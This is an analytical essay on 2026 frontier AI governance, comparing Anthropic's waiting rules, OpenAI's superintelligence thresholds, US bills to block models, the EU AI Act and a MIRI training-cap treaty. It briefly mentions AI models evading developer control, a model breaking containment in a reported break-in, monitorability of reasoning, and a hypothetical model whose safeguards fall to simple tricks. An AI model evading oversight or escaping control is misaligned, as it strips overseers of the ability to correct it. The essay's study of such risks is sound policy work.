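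Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. According to Freedom Bunker, the pause will last until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the programs that flag misuse. The pause must be very new or allow some exceptions, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, the latter only to vetted organisations.

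Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches gives the delay less weight, noting that products kept arriving and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, as a risk to investors in the registration statement for its stock market listing. One critic on X suspected that the company had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint.

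Tech Trenches believes that something was delayed, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. That inference is reasonable, but the filing is weaker evidence of why the delay happened. Outsiders saw neither the original start date nor a list of what has to be ready by January. Embedded evaluators could confirm both without revealing anything that would help a competitor.

The 14-day wait is even harder to check from outside, because it restricts how employees use a model that the public may not know exists. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step.

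### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Amodei mostly worries about models that are badly made or that improve too fast to check. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

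A company can clear most safety bars by proving that its model is safe, but under Altman and Brockman's first principle, a model could pass every safety test and still be too intelligent. Altman said on X that monitorability and alignment would limit progress for now, but that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. He called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

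The second principle, which is closer to Amodei's, would require a company to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ, but would also use other evaluations.

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, and a lower value means better prediction. Exame gives OpenAI's loss figures for GPT-3.5 (about 0.99) and GPT-4 (about 0.91). Assuming natural logarithms, these correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. A perplexity of 2.5 means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. He doesn't know which abilities, and he isn't suggesting that range as the limit.

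These figures come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. Other companies would get different figures on different text, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's. A regulator could solve both problems by using its own secret test text. But perplexity doesn't capture the gains from later training. It also doesn't show how far a model exceeds people, because people have no score on the same scale. It is therefore unsuitable by itself for the first principle, which is about the gap between models and people. Pachocki recommends combining several measures.

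The condition for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can observe what a model is doing and why. Pachocki gives the example of developing an alternative to reading the model's chain of thought. The condition resembles Senator Van Hollen's demand that OpenAI monitor GPT-6 Astra, but it would apply to every company and take effect before the next step in capability.

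OpenAI doesn't specify where the first threshold should be, who would verify that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. It also doesn't give governments a specific role. The table compares OpenAI's proposal with Anthropic's rule and the two bars in Amodei's outline.

| | Anthropic's trial rule | Amodei's waiting period | Amodei's safety standards | OpenAI's thresholds |
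|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Days since training ended | Elapsed days | Capability | Perplexity and other evaluations |
| Level | 14 days | 60 to 90 days | For an agency to set | Not stated |
| Consequence | New model may not do capability research | Same | Government may block training, internal use or release | No progress past the threshold |
| Judge | Anthropic | A qualified agency | A qualified agency | Not stated |
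| Release condition | The time passes | The time passes, unless the agency extends it | Proof of better safety | Proof of sufficient safeguards, starting with monitorability |

Altman and Brockman use OpenAI's own experience to argue for shared standards. They write that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other companies followed comparable standards. This is a good argument for a common rule, but it supports a law better than an agreement among companies, because if nobody verified the agreement, OpenAI would know no more about its competitors than before. Amodei also acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

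The two proposals are compatible, however. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI. A law could therefore use an improved version of OpenAI's measure to set the thresholds that his outline leaves blank.

### Whether the waits are long enough

How long a wait should be depends on what people have to do during it. In 2026, OpenAI took 25 days, from 7 August to 1 September, to confirm its suspicion that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyberattacks. METR and Redwood Research published their analysis of the Hugging Face break-in 44 days after the last events it covered. Both would fit into a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one. Laboratory trials on biological weapons take months, and once a fault is found, repairing it takes more time.

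In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes that 14 days is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate, and he wants the car to stop.

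Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that once RSI takes off it will take another six generations of Claude to reach the level he is worried about. Six 14-day waits under Anthropic's own rule would add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under Amodei's proposed law would add up to 12 to 18 months, which might achieve the lower end of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

These are upper limits, because older models would keep working during every wait. In Gan's model of the AI Futures Project's options, delaying the takeoff by one year took a lag of 21 months, so a lag of two or three months might achieve very little. Amodei can reply that the agency could extend the wait and that Anthropic may lengthen its own. That is a fair defence of the 60 to 90 days as a starting point, but the 14 days are difficult to defend as anything more than practice.

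If only one company had to wait longer, it would lose much of its lead. A law that bound every company would spread the delay among them, depending on how it defined the models that have to wait. Anthropic's rule covers each model that "advances the frontier", so a company that is only catching up would never have to wait. If a law used the same wording, the leading company's advantage would shrink with every new model it released, and companies with small leads are less willing to slow down for safety. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of capability would avoid this by also applying to companies that are catching up.

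The law would not bind Chinese companies, which Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind US companies. In the worst case, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead. Amodei thinks the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he would protect that advantage by limiting chip exports.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but wants it to start only when the company releases the model to the public (AdamYedidia 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). Patel argues that public release is risky, but less risky than letting a model build its successor. He therefore thinks a company should take the smaller risk first, and that if it isn't confident enough to release a model, it certainly shouldn't use that model for recursive self-improvement.

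Patel's version would prevent a company from improving its models in secret for several generations. It would also affect Anthropic immediately, because any model it was keeping off the market until its classifiers improved could not be used to help build the next one. However, the risks of releasing a model and of using it internally have different causes. A model may be unsafe to release because criminals could use it to attack hospitals, yet behave well for the company's own researchers. Under Patel's rule the company would have to leave such a model out of its research or release it too early, and commercial pressure would favour early release. The rule would be safer if an independent tester had to approve the release first.

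### Who would make the companies comply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, supports the call for risk assessments but asks who would audit them and decide what they must contain. He doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he has a similar concern about Anthropic. Anthropic has a safety framework written to satisfy California's SB 53 and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that the company will submit one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. He also argues that because the major developers already test their models before release, requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

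The power to block a model helps because it attaches a consequence to a bad result, but it doesn't define which results are bad. Without numerical thresholds to cite, an agency would find it hard to stop a training run worth billions of dollars over the company's objections.

The proposal also includes embedded evaluators, who Amodei said in September should be able to publish their main findings without company editorial control, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на „Антропик“*, a Bulgarian report on the essay. Thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment partly support his view.

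Some critics do not want such a regulator at all. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that everything depends on the regulator, and that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the established companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and keep others out. Rules meant for frontier developers would probably not apply to a start-up like his, but they would apply to one that grew into a frontier developer, just as it began to compete with Anthropic.

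Hot Air raises a related suspicion, arguing that the evaluators would come from a small group of AI safety organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so Amodei's associates would end up supervising his competitors. METR's findings have embarrassed Anthropic more than once, which is evidence against the claim that Anthropic controls METR. But the field is small and its members often know one another. A law could require evaluators to declare such ties, bar them from assessing companies they have worked for or invested in, and let companies appeal to a court. That would also restrain the officials Le Pogam worries about.

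### Amodei's reasons against a full pause

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He expects AI to bring great benefits, especially in medicine, and in September he recalled that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

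The first reason applies to a pause by the US alone. Thezvi thinks the US lead over China is larger and easier to manage than Amodei suggests, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. 24 Chasa lists four possible levels of international cooperation from the September essay: a ban on plainly dangerous uses, joint testing before release, a limit on the speed of RSI, and a broad slowdown or temporary halt. Amodei thought the last unlikely in the near future, because compliance would be hard to verify and some countries might cheat. This is only a partial answer to Thezvi, because it concerns whether a joint pause could work and leaves open whether Amodei would want one.

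A speed limit on RSI has some of the same problem. It may well be easier to check that a foreign company has stopped training altogether than to check that it isn't using its newest model for research. Training needs large numbers of chips, while checking a rule about use requires knowing what each task is for. Amodei's ranking makes more sense as a judgement about what governments would accept than about what inspectors could verify.

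His third reason depends most on trust. Thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, or why the company would notice in time if it couldn't. Amodei's promise to stop has no threshold and no outside judge. Nine months before he made that promise, Anthropic had withdrawn its earlier written commitment to pause.

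## Bills that would let a government block a model

In October 2026 Anthropic was promoting a draft bill in Congress that would let a federal judge stop a model. Politico obtained the draft, and NDTV's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Its Own AI Safety Bill To Lawmakers* relays the main terms. The government could stop a company from releasing or using a model only when large-scale harm was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

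These terms mirror California law, including SB 53, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The draft turns a framework that Anthropic published in June into legislative language. The framework covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

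### How a model would come before a judge

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its models. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department. Commerce would then have to ask a judge of the federal District Court for the District of Columbia to suspend the model, and no other federal agency or official could order a suspension.

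Suppose a company is two weeks from releasing a model, here called Heron. The company's evaluator finds that Heron can take over a replica of a regional power grid's control system in 30 of 100 attempts, and that simple tricks get past the safeguards against such requests. The evaluator estimates that a real attack would cause $3 billion in damage. If the evaluator finishes the assessment on a Monday, Commerce must be notified by Thursday.

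Commerce then has to convince the judge that the danger is imminent. The company's lawyers might reply that nobody is known to be planning an attack, and offer to release Heron only to vetted organisations. That offer could decide the case, because Commerce would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, according to the policy lawyer Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The judge would not have to defer to that explanation and would have to consider the harm a suspension does to the developer.

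If the judge thinks releasing Heron to vetted customers is safe enough, the release goes ahead. If not, the judge suspends it and can also stop the company from using Heron internally. The order would presumably state the condition for release, such as safeguards that survive a second round of attacks.

If the evaluator had instead estimated $900 million in damage and 45 serious injuries, Commerce would have no case, because both figures fall below the limits. Nobody can estimate the damage from a hypothetical attack that precisely, because it depends on assumptions such as how long the power stays off. The company's lawyers would contest those assumptions.

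### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in June

The draft is narrower than what Amodei had proposed four months earlier in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable in light of that assessment. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

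Under the October draft, the government has to show that a model is about to be catastrophic before blocking it, whereas an aircraft maker has to show that its aircraft is safe before anyone flies in it. The reported grounds for blocking a model also no longer include automated research, which Anthropic describes as one of the main reasons for concern. The draft is stronger than the June essay in one respect, since it covers internal use and the essay covered only deployment.

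OpenAI published its own plan on 2 June, eight days before Anthropic's. Khan (2026) reviewed it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The plan would require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, even if it found that a model could take over a power grid. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without the evaluation.

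The deadline protects developers from an understaffed agency that would otherwise hold up every model. But as Khan points out, it also makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep pace with every frontier release. A developer with a difficult model might benefit from submitting it when CAISI is busiest.

OpenAI's plan would rely on liability for its force. A company would have to answer in court for severe harm, with no blanket protection. Khan notes that OpenAI states this as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard. Liability might make the company more careful with Heron, but a lawsuit would begin only after a blackout.

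Khan's other main criticism is that several of the required tests don't exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards RSI, and OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop the methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan also questions the plan's reliance on a new industry of private auditors. There are only about five frontier developers, so government assessment could be faster and more independent.

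### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would give the government real power to block a model. OpenAI was supporting it by mid-September, according to a Politico report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked with him on it.

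According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that on 17 September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November, and that the bill could be part of a package eligible for a floor vote in December.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the same harm level as Anthropic's draft (death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage), but the harm must come from a single incident. Its list of causes is longer and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as acts without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

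The largest difference is that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use by emergency order, without first asking a judge. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent.

In Heron's case, the evaluator would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that the risk was imminent, even if the rest of the assessment was unfinished. The procedure would then run as follows:

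- **Day 0.** The Secretary serves a provisional order on the company, which must comply with it from then on.
- **Day 10.** This is the company's last chance to request a hearing. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, holds the hearing and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- **Day 40.** The Secretary must have decided, if the company waited until day 10 to ask.
- **Day 45.** The provisional order expires unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order.

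A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding each time based on current facts. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the risk is no longer imminent. If the company applies to have the order lifted, it must get an answer within 14 days. For a company that wants its model back, these terms are much clearer than the release conditions Anthropic and OpenAI set for their own halts in 2026.

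The company can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A judge may overturn a final order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Heron could therefore stay off the market for about six weeks before a judge considered whether Commerce had been right.

The order would also cover modified versions of Heron and any later model trained substantially on its outputs, so a company couldn't evade it by training an older model to imitate the suspended one. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day and, if the violation was wilful, up to 10 years in prison. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so the prison term would probably deter its executives more.

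How early the government could use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power depends largely on the word "imminent". Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom 2026). Read literally, the bill may already let the government act before then. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. The risk has to exist now, but the harm could be months away. A cautious Secretary might still wait for signs of an actual attack, and a court might agree.

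Fathom's concern is better founded for the bill's routine assessments. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed evaluator. At least every six months, the evaluator would report on whether the company's safeguards keep a model's catastrophic risks below its expected benefits. If the safeguards fell short, the evaluator would recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to say what it will do. The bill would fine a company for failing to respond, but it doesn't itself require the company to carry out the recommendations. Commerce would write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

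Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators, and companies would have a year after the department licensed the first available evaluator. The emergency power has no such delay, so the Secretary might have to use it without an evaluator's help for the first year or more.

Other bills are competing with this one. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks (The News, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). A House "kill switch" bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*).

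### Powers and promises already in place

The Commerce Department's June order relied on export controls and led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although no judge or evaluator had found the models dangerous. The News reports that access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has said the company's draft would leave export controls in place. A government that didn't want to wait for a judge could therefore use them again. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a government could still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping the model from a foreign rival.

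The European Union has a broader power over models on its market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to reduce a serious systemic risk from a general-purpose model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission doesn't have to predict 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage to do this. It may first negotiate with the company and accept binding commitments instead. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce this power and fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power covers only the EU market, so the makers of Heron could still sell it in the US and use it in their own research there.

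The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives nobody the power to block a model. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If the auditor discovered what Heron can do to a power grid, the company's directors could still approve its release. In an interview with Rubio-Licht about outside testing in general, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that testers can't change what companies do without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find.

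| Proposal or power | Grounds for blocking a model | Who decides | Covers internal use? | What lifts the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan, June | None | Nobody | No block | No block |
| Anthropic's proposal, June | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | The government, after an outside assessment | No | Not stated |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Imminent risk above the harm level | Commerce Secretary, with court review of final orders | Yes | Meeting the criteria in the order, the end of the imminent risk, or expiry |
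| EU AI Act, enforceable since August | Serious systemic risk, or a breach of the Act | European Commission | Aimed at models on the EU market | No fixed criteria |
| White House accord, September | None | Nobody | No block | No block |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Imminent risk above the harm level, from three sources | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Yes | Not reported |

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

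In comments that thezvi quotes, Charlie Bullock, who has written on federal AI bills for the Institute for Law & AI, gave Anthropic some credit for a "pretty reasonable AI safety bill". But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important ways. It gives the government hardly any authority to write detailed rules, and its emergency power is harder to use. He argued that political momentum had moved towards safety since July, so a new bill should go further than FRONTIER.

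Bullock also objected that the government wouldn't license the evaluators under Anthropic's draft. Companies choose and pay them, so without licensing he expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would license them, check their independence from the industry and revoke the licence of any evaluator whose methods failed. He did prefer Anthropic's draft for specifying that auditors work on a continuing basis and for giving them better access to information.

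Others, including Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, accused Anthropic of contradicting itself. In its June framework, Anthropic said Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules at least match the framework's strongest measures. Bores argued that the draft is weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, for instance on internal use and reporting deadlines, so by Anthropic's own standard it shouldn't override state laws. The draft leaves out the category of automated research, which supports his claim that it falls short of the framework.

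The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Calvin was angrier about a provision that appears to stop states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model to protect their citizens from imminent catastrophe. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a decree of this kind, which would bar further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin thinks the draft would, overall, leave people less protected than existing law does.

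The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting, though states could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The act grew out of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it was worse than nothing as written because of its sweeping effect on state laws.

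Khan warned that OpenAI's plan could override state laws before the federal replacement worked, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. Its section on state laws has no start date, while companies would have at least a year to publish the safety frameworks the Act requires. The section forbids states from imposing "new" obligations, so a state could argue that its existing law survives in the meantime. But Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Congress could avoid this dispute by keeping each state rule in force until its federal equivalent takes effect.

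Cimino defended the draft in a statement that thezvi reproduces and answers point by point. He said Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that it did not include everything the company wants in law. He also said some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't limit state or federal regulation. Anthropic wants any override of state laws to be narrow, he said, and will revise the text to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model.

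Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but he conceded that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Thezvi replied that those dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, and that even for ordinary dangers the government can get a temporary court order without notifying the other side. He wants a formal procedure in which the government takes the model down first and the company can then quickly challenge the decision in court.

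Anthropic has some reason to fear abuse. Besides the export order in June, it clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year after questioning how the military was using its AI, as the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) recounts. Bullock acknowledged that the powers Anthropic had weakened were the ones a president who disliked a particular company could most easily misuse. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons and notice to Congress within three days, but a political appointee makes the decision and then rules on the company's objections. A better compromise would let Commerce stop a model immediately but require it to persuade a judge within a week or two. The company would lose days of business if the Secretary was wrong, and a judge would not have to rush a decision on whether a dangerous model could keep running.

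The harm level has fewer defenders. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken it from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. Thezvi objected that the Hugging Face break-in would have triggered nothing, because it came nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But by Cimino's account it would have triggered a report, since the draft requires a company to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Commerce could also have argued that the break-in revealed a risk of something much worse. But it would have had to prove that the larger catastrophe was imminent, and the hackers were apparently after the answers to a test.

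Cimino also said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new for Anthropic to have worked out whether or how to turn them into policy language. In his 30 November outline, Amodei returns to a test of unacceptable risk, which is closer to his June position than to the draft Anthropic was circulating in October.

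## Training caps and bans on superintelligence

Governments can use these blocking powers only after somebody has judged how dangerous a particular model is. A training cap removes that step by forbidding any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, whatever its capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a cap in a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do so safely. They think reaching that point could take decades.

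The US and China would lead the coalition and press other countries to join, using economic sanctions if necessary. People could keep using the models they have, but no company could train another frontier model.

### The limits on training

The limits depend on how many FLOP a training run uses and whether it creates a new model or improves an existing one.

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Pre-training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
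|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A developer whose run needs approval may use only techniques on a list kept by the coalition's technical body. The limit on further training is lower because it also covers models companies trained before the treaty. Otherwise a company could take a model it had already trained with 10²⁷ FLOP and use another 10²⁴ to make it stronger.

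As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, so 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. That is a substantial model, but one forum writer guessed that Anthropic's Mythos took a thousand times as much compute.

Scher and colleagues set the cap this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a cap set too high could be fatal. They also expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a model trained at the cap would be more capable than one trained with the same compute today. Several models close to the 2025 frontier were only slightly above the cap. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴. These are good reasons for a low cap, but they don't show why it should be 10²⁴ rather than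 10²³. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need more study.

They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI abilities and the US lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They argue that these losses are worth accepting because many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 would weigh the losses quite differently and would see little benefit in the treaty.

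### FLOP lines in existing law

The European Union and California have also set legal thresholds for training compute, but crossing one only adds to a developer's duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning, to decide which developers must publish safety information and report incidents.

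Both laws use compute only as a first filter, as the Frontier Model Forum and Heim and Koessler recommend. If a harmless model exceeds either law's threshold, the developer only has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Under the MIRI cap, nobody could build that model. Scher and colleagues would reply that if a dangerous model were allowed, nobody could correct the mistake.

The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, so it would also prohibit models too small to receive special scrutiny under current law. Legislators may find that hard to accept. But the legal thresholds reflect what legislators could agree on at the time, and nobody has shown that models below them are safe.

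Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* in March 2025. Crossing a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the company's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A pause would therefore depend on the institutes' judgement of risk, the kind of judgement the MIRI cap is meant to avoid.

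### Finding and watching the chips

The MIRI coalition would enforce the caps by finding the world's existing AI chips, tracking new ones and monitoring how all of them are used. Its members would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need physical access to the chips at first, because tamper-resistant devices that report how a chip is used are still at an early stage.

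Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

Each H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would take four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too slow to be much of a threat. But it could reach the 10²³ limit for improving an existing model in about five months, and the 10²² line, above which a run needs approval, in about 15 days. The cluster's limited memory provides some protection by restricting the size of the models it could train. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, while a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2,000 gigabytes before training begins. Smaller models would still fit, and the coalition would have no inspector there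 to detect the training.

Someone could also split a training run among several small clusters. The treaty counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to find the sites.

A country might also break the treaty openly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours and reach 10²⁷ in less than eight months. Other countries would have those months to respond, first with diplomacy and sanctions, then by disrupting the project if those failed. Scher and colleagues considered having the coalition take existing chips and chip factories out of service, which might take a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips running so that people could still use today's models.

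Part of the draft treaty is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 countries have joined. That treaty probably reduced the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea left to build its own. The world has survived these four failures, but Scher and colleagues don't think it could survive one with superintelligence, so their treaty would have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

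### How better algorithms weaken a cap

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a run at the cap would achieve as much in two years as a run nine times larger does now. In a little over six years, it would match a run of 10²⁷ FLOP today, so if the cap were not revised, legal models would catch up with the current frontier by about 2033.

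The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken at the same rate. To give the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three years. Eventually the coalition would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A steady decline in the compute needed would give the coalition time to lower its limits, but a jump might come with little warning.

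The treaty therefore bans research as well as large training runs. Nobody could work on more capable general-purpose AI, or on methods that would make violations harder to detect. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Scher and colleagues dislike the idea of restricting research, but they argue that progress comes from both compute and algorithms, so it would continue if only one were limited.

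The research ban is much harder to verify than the cap. Large training runs need thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, but someone can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a small cluster. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to interview many of them and protect those who report violations. AI systems now do much of the research at leading companies, so a small secret team with a good existing model could probably achieve more today than in 2025.

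### Whether extra inference can replace training

A cap on training doesn't limit the extra inference that can improve a model's results. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this could undermine training thresholds. In the worst case he describes, enough inference could make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

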